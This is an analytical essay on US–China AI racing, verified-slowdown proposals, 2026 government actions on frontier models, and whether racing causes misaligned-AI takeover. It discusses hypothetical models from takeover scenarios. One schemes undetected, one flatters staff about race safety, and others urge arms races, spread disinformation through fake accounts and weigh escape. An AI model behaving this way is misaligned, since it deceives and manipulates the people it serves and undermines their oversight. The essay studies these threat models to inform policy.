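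According to Rendall and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a project. Bombing data centres might be more effective, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a project that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

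The threat of sabotage is most believable when an intelligence explosion is already under way, but by then there may be only weeks left to act. An earlier attack would have more time to work, but leaders would have less evidence that they needed it. Sabotage also doesn't show whether a model is misaligned. It could give a careful developer more time, but it might also persuade the victim to hide its project and take bigger risks to catch up.

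### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that the narrative of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of these people probably believe the narrative, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and could gain from competitive policies.

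The main evidence that China isn't racing is its behaviour. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China isn't obviously trying in public to beat the United States to superintelligence. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret project, though a very large one would be hard to hide.

Alibaba's plans are the clearest evidence on the other side. They show that a leading Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the government has joined a race, although ambitious companies might still draw it into one. NBC News also reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

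In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will eventually let a leader keep and extend its advantage indefinitely. So even if China isn't racing now, a dangerous race could start later.

Talk of a race could help bring one about. In the trust dilemma, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a Chinese government that thought the United States had a 30 percent chance of holding back would hold back too. If American speeches and spending lowered that estimate to 5 percent, it would race. The US government could then point to China's new programme as proof that it had been right.

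This gives American leaders a reason to be careful about calling AI a race, but it doesn't help them choose a response if China has already decided to compete. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking China and to bring Chinese experts into international discussions of AI safety. Leonard Dung co-wrote both their paper and the moratorium game, so the two aren't independent support for restraint.

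### A proposal for a verified slowdown

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In an interview with Lawfare, a legal publication, Daniel Kokotajlo compares five plans that American leaders might choose from:

| Plan | What the United States does | Agreement with China? |
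|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead | No |
| B | Slows down and holds China back through export controls, sabotage or military strikes | No |
| A | Develops AI slowly, with mutual inspections | Yes |
| S | Shuts down advanced development | Yes |

Kokotajlo estimates the American lead at about six months, which limits how much the United States can slow down under plan C. Under plan A, China also agrees to slow down, which removes that limit.

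Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They would find existing chips through customer records and power use, and expect to locate about 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would then go to data centres that both sides could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

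Data centres that serve customers would have slow connections between chips, which would make them very inefficient for training new models. Training would take place in separate centres, and companies would publish almost everything about it except the finished models. Both countries would raise the permitted level of AI capability together until it matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then hold it there for several years and use those systems to work on alignment.

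China might accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. It is less clear why the United States would give up its lead. The scenario largely leaves this unexplained and assumes that American leaders make wise decisions, while other governments behave as they normally would. In AI 2027, by contrast, the president refuses a pause because the United States is winning.

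The plan also creates a danger. If the agreement collapsed after several years of construction, both sides would have far more computing power than when they signed it. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. The plan therefore makes it possible to destroy the new data centres if the agreement fails, which is a form of deterrence by sabotage that the two sides would arrange in advance.

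*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half an agreement, because it gives a lot of detail about making computing visible but no procedures for making decisions. Such procedures matter because inspectors might agree about what a company was training and still disagree about whether it was safe. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement said the scenario leaves out the possibility that the government might take over the companies if AI became the main issue in American politics.

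Kokotajlo now doubts the scenario's order of events, in which little important regulation happens until the agreement with China. He told Lawfare that strict American rules should probably come first, since they would be easier to pass and would make an agreement more likely. Defenders of racing would object that this is the unilateral slowdown they warn against.

### Where the two sides disagree

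Much of the dispute is about the size of the risk of losing control. Suppose that racing alone raised a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, as in the example above, whatever that risk was. With a 2 percent risk, the state would pause only if *C* were above about 18. With a 40 percent risk, it would pause even if disaster were no worse than defeat. Two governments that feared each other equally could therefore make opposite choices because they disagreed about alignment.

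Katzke and Futerman also assume that well-informed governments will recognise both the power of superintelligence and the risk of losing control of it, but real leaders might accept only one of these, or neither. A leader who believed in the power but not the risk would race, while one who believed in neither would have no reason to race, threaten sabotage or sign a treaty.

Evidence on whether American leaders care about AI safety is mixed. In July 2026 Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety, but later that year Rendall and colleagues still saw little concern for alignment. Even leaders who understand the danger may have other priorities. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

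Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control usually fails because inspections either miss cheating or reveal too many military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid this problem because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are easy to see, and no country's economy would depend on it yet. Verification would be harder under *AI 2040*, which allows AI to keep improving up to the level of the best human experts. Inspectors would have to see how companies train their models, since a data centre would look much the same from outside whether or not it was being used to break the rules.

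Both approaches depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a country secretly using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A much more efficient training method could make that time far shorter. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted to restrict the sharing of research and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could use it in secret. Publishing research would prevent governments from having that advantage over outsiders, but it would give the method to everyone.

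Sharing alignment research is easier, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side had to trust the other or inspect its weapons for this to help. But a better alignment method would reduce the risk of takeover only if governments took the time to use it.

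## 2026: what governments have done, set against the scenarios

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Nothing like this happens in AI 2027's chapters on 2026, where the fictional company OpenBrain assures the government that its model will refuse to help criminals, and then releases it. The real government was worried about hacking and foreign spies rather than misaligned AI, but its actions are some of the first evidence of what officials do when a company releases a model that frightens them.

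### The Pentagon's quarrel with a supplier

Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department thought these limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both uses. When talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had almost always reserved for adversaries such as China.

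The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime.

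In late August a judge in the first case blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Within a week Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026), presumably because of the second designation. The August ruling also didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and a government lawyer said the department meant to finish phasing it out by September 30 (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*).

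In AI 2027, the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, slowed only by its own bureaucracy. The real department broke with Anthropic, one of the three leading American laboratories. It could do so because OpenAI and xAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept its limits or do without its models.

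In this case, competition between companies weakened a restriction on military AI. That doesn't show that OpenAI and xAI gave way because they were competing, since they may never have wanted the same restrictions. The dispute was about what people might do with AI that obeys them, so it is relevant to takeover mainly because a misaligned model could use the autonomous weapons.

### Clauses about careless rivals

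AI companies had already allowed for this kind of pressure in their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, publicly admit the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more careful than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

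These clauses show that both companies expected competition to make strict safeguards harder to justify. The clauses are only permissions, though, and a company could keep one for years without using it.

They also work differently from the 2013 race model, in which the leader takes more risks because a rival is close. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival being careless, however far behind that rival is. If every developer had to stay more careful than the one it was responding to, the least careful developer could never use the clause, and no other developer could use it to become less careful than that one. The danger comes from a developer that has no such rule, which might well be the case for a foreign government's project.

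### An order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. Support grew in Washington for checking such models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug". President Trump was due to sign an order on AI in May, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. According to Just Security, he did so out of concern that the order could slow American companies in their race with China.

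He signed a revised version on June 2. A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, compares it with a leaked text of the earlier draft. The one major difference it finds is that the government would get up to 30 days to review a model instead of 90. So the worry about China may have shortened the review, but it didn't prevent one.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered security agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and to select those partners together with officials. The section of the order setting out these measures states that nothing in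 it authorises compulsory licensing.

The tests would be of limited use against takeover. They might identify models that could escape, since a misaligned model would probably need to hack well to do so, but they wouldn't show whether a model would try.

A bigger problem is that the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use has no date to count from. OpenBrain does this in AI 2027, where the misaligned Agent-4 does its damage inside the company. The actual order lets a developer ask officials whether a model still in development is covered, but doesn't require it to.

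### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 pm on June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

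Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had described only a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that almost no company could release a new leading model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

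Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law. It objected to how officials had made this decision.

The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence, including China's and Russia's. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it doesn't have that power yet. One of Anthropic's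 customers sued.

Other departments didn't formally review the decision either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the law didn't require such a review.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models, while the department kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

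Before that dispute was over, the government asked OpenAI to limit its initial release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release around July 8.

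### Licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together create a licensing regime, although none does so alone. The government now influences what standards the most advanced models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. OpenAI complied with a request, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

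Adam Conner developed his point in October in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare (Conner, 2026). The government had finished its testing framework in August without publishing it, and Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question has a parallel in AI 2027, where Britain's AI safety institute knows nothing about OpenBrain's best models. Anthropic had let the real British institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so a ban on sharing would remove an existing check.

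Conner works for a left-leaning think tank and distrusts this administration, but others with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June.

"Licensing" describes who decides, but the process was less orderly than the word suggests. Licence applicants can normally look up the criteria, whereas Anthropic learned what the government objected to only after releasing its models, and only verbally. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials also planned to exempt lower-cost open models. This matters because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

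The administration's next steps were again voluntary. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the agreement as self-regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

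In December the companies accepted dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

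The auditors have no deadline. If they are allowed to examine models that a company uses only internally, they could fill the gap that the June order left. They would still have less power than AI 2027's Oversight Committee, which can stop the use of a model.

Intelligence agencies have a large role in these measures. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the June order covers, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the December dates. Neither agency runs an AI project, so this is well short of security-state control. But some of the secrecy described in the scenarios already exists. The LessWrong post objects that most laboratory staff lack clearance, so they may be unable to learn how the testing works.

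In its June 2026 letter, the Commerce Department also barred all of Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. It restored their access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. In the AI 2027 scenario, some of OpenBrain's foreign staff lose access to its models under new security rules about a year later, in May 2027.

### Rivalry as a reason to hold a model back

Officials used the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. In May they argued against reviewing models because a review might slow American companies down, and in June they argued for restricting two models because foreign intelligence services might use them. Trump's general view of the race hadn't softened by September, when he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

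The US government became much more involved in AI in 2026 and delayed three models, while its rivalry with China continued as before. At the September meeting, Trump also backed the rapid building of data centres. Greater state involvement therefore doesn't necessarily make the race faster or slower. A scenario writer who gives the government a bigger part still has to decide which effect it has, and at which stage of a model's life.

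The delays affected only the release of models. The June letter did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, or its American staff from using Fable 5 in their research. RANE warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory, but a 19-day interruption is too short to test this, especially since research could continue.

Restraint would slow progress more if it applied to the research itself. At the speed OpenBrain reaches by August 2027, stopping for 19 days would lose about 475 days of ordinary progress. A government that tolerated the delays of 2026 might not tolerate that.

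The June decision was also easier than the one in AI 2027. Keeping a hacking model away from foreigners protects the United States from its rivals, so fear of China and caution about the model were both reasons to do it. Those two concerns conflict when OpenBrain's committee considers Agent-4, because the model is the source of the American lead and its danger comes from American researchers continuing to rely on it. Withholding a model from enemies does not show that a government would stop using the model itself.

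Restricting a model can also create distrust abroad. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, more than a dozen governments don't want to depend on the United States, so they run a model they have reason to distrust. European lawmakers haven't suggested anything that reckless, but the June letter gave them a concrete reason to want independence.

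### China's missing national project

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. Until then, Chinese companies rely on smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. A collective led by DeepCent soon has almost half of the country's AI computing power, and its guarded site has enough electricity for what would be the largest single cluster of AI chips in the world.

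The public record for 2026 looks quite different from the scenarios. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the leading Chinese developers, are still separate companies. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China didn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and the Cairo Review had described a government that steers private laboratories without needing to own them.

| | AI 2027's account of 2026 | What happened |
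|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and leading companies | Quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain | Breaks with Anthropic; OpenAI and xAI accept its terms |
| Models that can hack | OpenBrain assures the government that they will refuse malicious requests | A reported way round the safeguards leads to export controls |
| Release | OpenBrain decides | The government has two models withdrawn and a third delayed |
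| Chinese companies | Start merging into one collective | Remain separate |

AI 2027's writers have moved their forecasts for AGI later since they published, so the Chinese national project it describes may still happen, but later. The merger in the scenario takes a year, and it would be hard for outsiders to see the early stages, when companies share ideas. On the evidence so far, though, the scenario expected too much state control in China and too little government interference in the United States.

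The U.S. government hasn't started a national AGI project either. Thirteen months after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, Congress passed a law directing the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) lists the committee's duties, which include forecasting the path to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and examining whether commanders could override AGI systems. The committee's report is due to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part will be public.

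## Cause, condition or separate dimension: how to classify racing

Readers of AI 2027 can agree about every event in it and still disagree about whether racing caused the takeover. One thinks it did, because the committee kept using Agent-4 for fear of falling behind China. Another thinks misalignment was the cause and the race only provided the opportunity. A third might find the argument pointless and record how intense the race was, alongside how fast AI progressed and how many AI systems took over.

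How racing is classified affects which remedies people consider. If racing is a cause, ending the race should prevent some takeovers. If it is a condition, ending the race helps only to the extent that models are misaligned, and better alignment research might help just as much. Classifying it as a separate dimension leaves open what effect ending the race would have.

### Two accounts of what a cause is

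Philosophers have the same difficulty with ordinary events such as house fires, and John Mackie's account of causes handles it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains that a short circuit can't burn down a house by itself. There must also be oxygen and no sprinkler system. Together these conditions are sufficient for the fire but not necessary, because an arsonist with petrol could also have burned the house down. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. It counts as a cause of the fire if the other conditions in its set were also present.

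Takeovers could have a similar structure. Suppose that any of these sets would be enough to bring one about:

- a misaligned model (M), ambiguous evidence about it (A) and a close rival (R)
- a misaligned model (M) and an overconfident developer with no rivals (O)
- a misaligned model (M) that becomes superintelligent overnight (S)

In symbols, a takeover happens if and only if (M ∧ A ∧ R) ∨ (M ∧ O) ∨ (M ∧ S), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The race (R) is an INUS condition because the first set of conditions is sufficient only with it, while the other two are sufficient without it. Misalignment (M) belongs to all three sets by definition.

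Mackie's account gives oxygen the same standing as the short circuit, though, so it doesn't separate causes from conditions. People tell them apart by what Mackie calls the causal field, the background they take for granted. For example, nobody lists a person's birth among the causes of their death, although they couldn't have died without it. Two people could therefore describe the same set of circumstances and name different causes of a takeover. A diplomat who takes misalignment for granted may blame the race, while an engineer who takes rivalry between great powers for granted may blame misalignment.

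On James Woodward's account, roughly, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the intervention mustn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X. For instance, if patients recover because taking a pill makes them hopeful, their recovery doesn't show that the drug works.

Woodward's account also explains why counting the scenarios that contain both a race and a takeover isn't enough to show that one causes the other. Low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading often falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring one. Race intensity may be partly like the barometer reading. As AI becomes more capable, governments have more to lose by falling behind, and a misaligned model has a better chance of taking over. Intense races and takeovers would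 then tend to occur together even if racing didn't make takeover more likely. Testing whether it does means asking what would happen if the race stopped and AI remained just as capable.

### Racing as a cause

The case for calling racing a cause is strongest when someone gives it as the reason for not stopping. In AI 2027, opponents of a slowdown argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. Without DeepCent they would have only the first argument, and inconclusive evidence is at least as good a reason to run more tests as to keep going.

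This suggests testing whether the takeover still happens when the race is removed and everything else stays the same. That is hard to do because most ways of ending a race also change other things. A treaty might bring in foreign inspectors, who could discover that a model was misaligned. A merger of all the competitors would leave fewer independent experts to notice misalignment. If takeovers became rarer after a treaty, the inspections might explain more of the drop than the end of the race.

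The test can also miss a cause that has a backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gunman who kills someone while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would still have died without the first shot, yet the first gunman is clearly the killer. Woodward and others deal with this by assuming that the second gunman doesn't shoot, then asking what difference the first shot makes. Geneticists do something similar when a spare gene takes over from one they have switched off.

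OpenBrain's leaders may have had a backup reason to continue, since they would have lost a lot of power by slowing down. Suppose they didn't need to use that reason because competition with China gave them a better argument. A historian explaining the vote should then leave it out, and would probably conclude that the race determined the result. But a government considering a treaty should include it, because the leaders could still use it to justify continuing after the race ended.

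If fear of China and hope of profit would each have persuaded six members alone, removing either one changes nothing, and the removal test wrongly implies that neither mattered. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test avoids this mistake, and courts use it for similar cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Under this test, fear of China and hope of profit would both count as causes.

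### Racing as a condition

If removing the race would prevent a takeover, then racing mattered, but it could be either a cause or a condition. Removing a condition can also prevent an outcome, as removing the oxygen would have prevented the house fire. A second test is whether racing matters only when a model is already misaligned and the evidence about it is ambiguous.

The case for calling racing a condition is that a race can't end in an AI takeover without a misaligned model, whatever other harm it does. On this view, racing matters because it affects what people do with a misaligned model they already have.

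A race has more influence when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous. A government that knew its model was hostile would have little reason to race ahead with it, since the model would be the winner. If nobody suspected anything, people would use the model even without a rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that developers wouldn't catch a model like Agent-4 scheming. In that case there would be no memo and no vote, and the race could cause harm only at other points in the scenario.

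At some of those points, racing is a cause of the takeover in the strict sense, not just a condition, because it helps create the misalignment. Rushing a model's development can make the model more likely to be misaligned, as when OpenBrain switches to models whose reasoning people can't read.

A race may also change what a misaligned model decides to do. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because it has more to gain by staying. But Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a model might risk an escape if it expected a hurried developer to respond with ineffective retraining. Later, a race can lead people to give the model weapons and factories. Both effects still depend on the model being misaligned, so racing counts as a condition here too, although neither effect requires anyone to vote on ambiguous evidence.

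Together, the two tests distinguish three cases. If removing the race would make no difference to a takeover, racing is neither a cause nor a condition of it. If removing the race would make a difference only because racing affected what people did with an already misaligned model, racing is a condition. If the race also helped make the model misaligned, it is a cause.

### An illustrative calculation

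Some invented numbers show how these paths differ. Suppose a new model has a 0.4 probability of being misaligned, and that if people deploy a misaligned model, it takes over with probability 0.5. Tests give ambiguous warnings, and people deploy the model anyway with probability 0.2 without a race and 0.7 with one. The risk of takeover is the product of the three probabilities, so the race raises it from 4 percent (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5) to 14 percent (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5).

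If haste also raises the probability of misalignment to 0.6, the risk is 21 percent. In the last row of the table, the race also gives the model weapons, which raises the model's chance of success to 0.8.

| What the race changes | Misaligned | Deployed despite warnings | Takeover if deployed | Risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no race) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4% | None |
| Deployment only | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 14% | Condition |
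| Misalignment only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% | Cause |
| Misalignment and deployment | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21% | Both |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 34% | Both |

When the race affects both misalignment and deployment, it adds 17 percentage points of risk. It would add 10 if it affected only deployment and 2 if it affected only misalignment. The other 5 come from the combination, because misaligned models add more risk when the race also makes people more willing to deploy them. There is no correct way to divide those 5 points, so nobody can say exactly how much of the added risk comes from racing as a cause and how much from racing as a condition.

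For a single takeover, the removal test can establish how likely it is that removing the race would have prevented it. If the race affects only deployment and never makes anyone more careful, 14 out of 100 races end in takeover, and 4 of those takeovers would have happened anyway. Removing the race would have prevented the other 10, or 71 percent. If the race also raises the probability of misalignment, the share rises to 17 of 21, or 81 percent. Removing misalignment would have prevented every takeover in both cases.

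The harm a race does depends heavily on how likely misalignment is. If the probability of misalignment were 0.05 with or without a race, the race would add about 1 percentage point of risk through deployment, compared with more than 22 points if the probability were 0.9. Two people could therefore agree about how governments behave under pressure and still disagree about whether racing is a serious problem.

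The strength of the evidence matters as well. The next table keeps the probability of misalignment at 0.4 and varies how clear the warnings are. Its deployment figures are also invented.

| Evidence that the model is misaligned | Deployed without a race | Deployed with a race | Risk without a race | Risk with a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0.95 | 1 | 19% | 20% |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4% | 14% |
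| Almost conclusive | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4% | 1% |

On these assumptions, the race adds 10 percentage points when the warnings are ambiguous and 1 or less in the other cases. Better tests would reduce the effect of racing even if the race stayed just as intense. The risk in the table is highest when there are no warnings at all.

Racing could also reduce the risk in some ways. In AI 2027, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help turn the American public against AI, and public pressure is one reason the committee slows down in the slowdown ending. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, competition leads to early releases, which have a similar effect.

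If the harmful and helpful effects of racing cancelled out exactly, ending the race would leave the total risk unchanged. In the example, a race that raises the probability of deployment to 0.7 would have to cut the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to about 0.11 to bring the risk back to 4 percent. Early warnings would probably not cut it that much, but it is still a mistake to assume that every effect of a race changes the risk in the same direction.

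### Racing as a separate dimension

A classification should treat race intensity as a separate dimension if it can vary while the other features stay the same, even if it is correlated with them. Doctors, for example, record height and weight separately, although tall people tend to weigh more.

Racing passes this test with respect to the type of misalignment. The AI in a brain-in-a-box scenario can be outer or inner misaligned whether or not a race came first. Haste makes misalignment more likely but doesn't determine which kind occurs.

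Racing is more closely tied to speed. The more chances people have to stop, the more a scenario depends on something that keeps them going, which helps to explain why the slow scenarios of 2021 need strong competitive pressures. In a sudden takeover, people may need to make only one bad decision, and with the numbers above, a race makes that decision 3.5 times as likely. If people have to continue after three separate warnings, with the same probabilities each time, the chance that they do so is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, without a race and 0.7³, or 34 percent, with one. The race then makes the outcome about 43 times as likely. This calculation treats the three decisions as independent, although someone who has ignored two warnings may be quicker to ignore a third.

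Even without a race, a monopoly could gradually hand over decisions to AI for years because life kept improving and nobody could identify any harm. None of the seven scenarios from 2021 quite matches this case, but nothing rules it out. At the other extreme, AI 2027 combines rapid progress with an intense race. Speed and racing can therefore vary separately, even if writers tend to combine them in the same few ways.

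The number of AI systems is the hardest case to classify. In its comments on the 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project lists more haste, earlier release, and a wider variety of powerful models as the main effects of a close contest between several developers. More competitors therefore tend to mean more AI systems, but not necessarily more systems in control at the end. The two rival projects in AI 2027's race ending produce a single joint successor, and in the 2019 soft takeoff scenario one project gets ahead of all the others.

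Racing qualifies as a separate dimension, and it can also be a cause or a condition in a particular scenario. The dimension is a way to record racing, while "cause" and "condition" describe what racing does in that scenario. A researcher can record the intensity of the race in one column and its role in another. Recording only the intensity would be a mistake because it leaves out whether the race changed anyone's decision.

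### When the race is partly a result of the story

The tests so far treat the race as existing before the trouble starts. In many scenarios, though, it intensifies as the story goes on, and sometimes the misaligned AI causes this.

In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 shrinks the American lead and makes Americans more conscious of being in an arms race. The government then becomes more secretive and starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees to protect its discoveries. By 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each urge their own side to arm against the other, so the race is partly a means by which the AIs take over.

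AI systems could affect the race even without planning to. In April 2027, before Agent-4 exists, OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-3 what it thinks of the AI race. Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear on such questions, and it answers that current methods seem to be working well so far. An AI that does this could make a race seem safer than it is.

This makes "remove the race" ambiguous. It could mean removing the rivalry in 2026, before the theft; removing it in October 2027, just before the vote; or removing only the extra hostility that Agent-5 stirs up in 2028. The answers may differ, because by 2028 people have already given Agent-5 control of OpenBrain's computing power.

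Woodward's interventions also leave out an AI's influence on the race. An intervention on race intensity replaces everything that previously determined it, so an intensity set to zero stays there whatever an AI tells the generals. A real treaty couldn't guarantee that. Suppose a treaty ends the race, but a misaligned model that is already advising leaders has a 50 percent chance of convincing them that the other side is cheating. The probability of deployment is then halfway between 0.2 and 0.7, or 0.45. The treaty cuts the risk of takeover from 14 to 9 percent, whereas a treaty that the model couldn't undermine would cut it to 4 percent.

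It seems reasonable to count hostility that a misaligned AI has stirred up as part of how it takes over rather than as an independent cause. But the earlier rivalry is still partly to blame, because officials who regarded China as a friend might have dismissed Agent-5's advice. How much the original rivalry mattered depends on whether leaders who were less hostile to begin with would have believed the same arguments from the AI.

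The same test is useful for the AI Futures Project scenario. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally use tens of thousands of disguised online accounts to spread distrust of the United States. Agent-4 also helps hackers and terrorists, which makes desperate governments more willing to let it run their police and cyberdefences. Yet China's leaders already thought the United States wanted to dominate the world, and many other governments feared being left behind, so Agent-4 worsened existing distrust.

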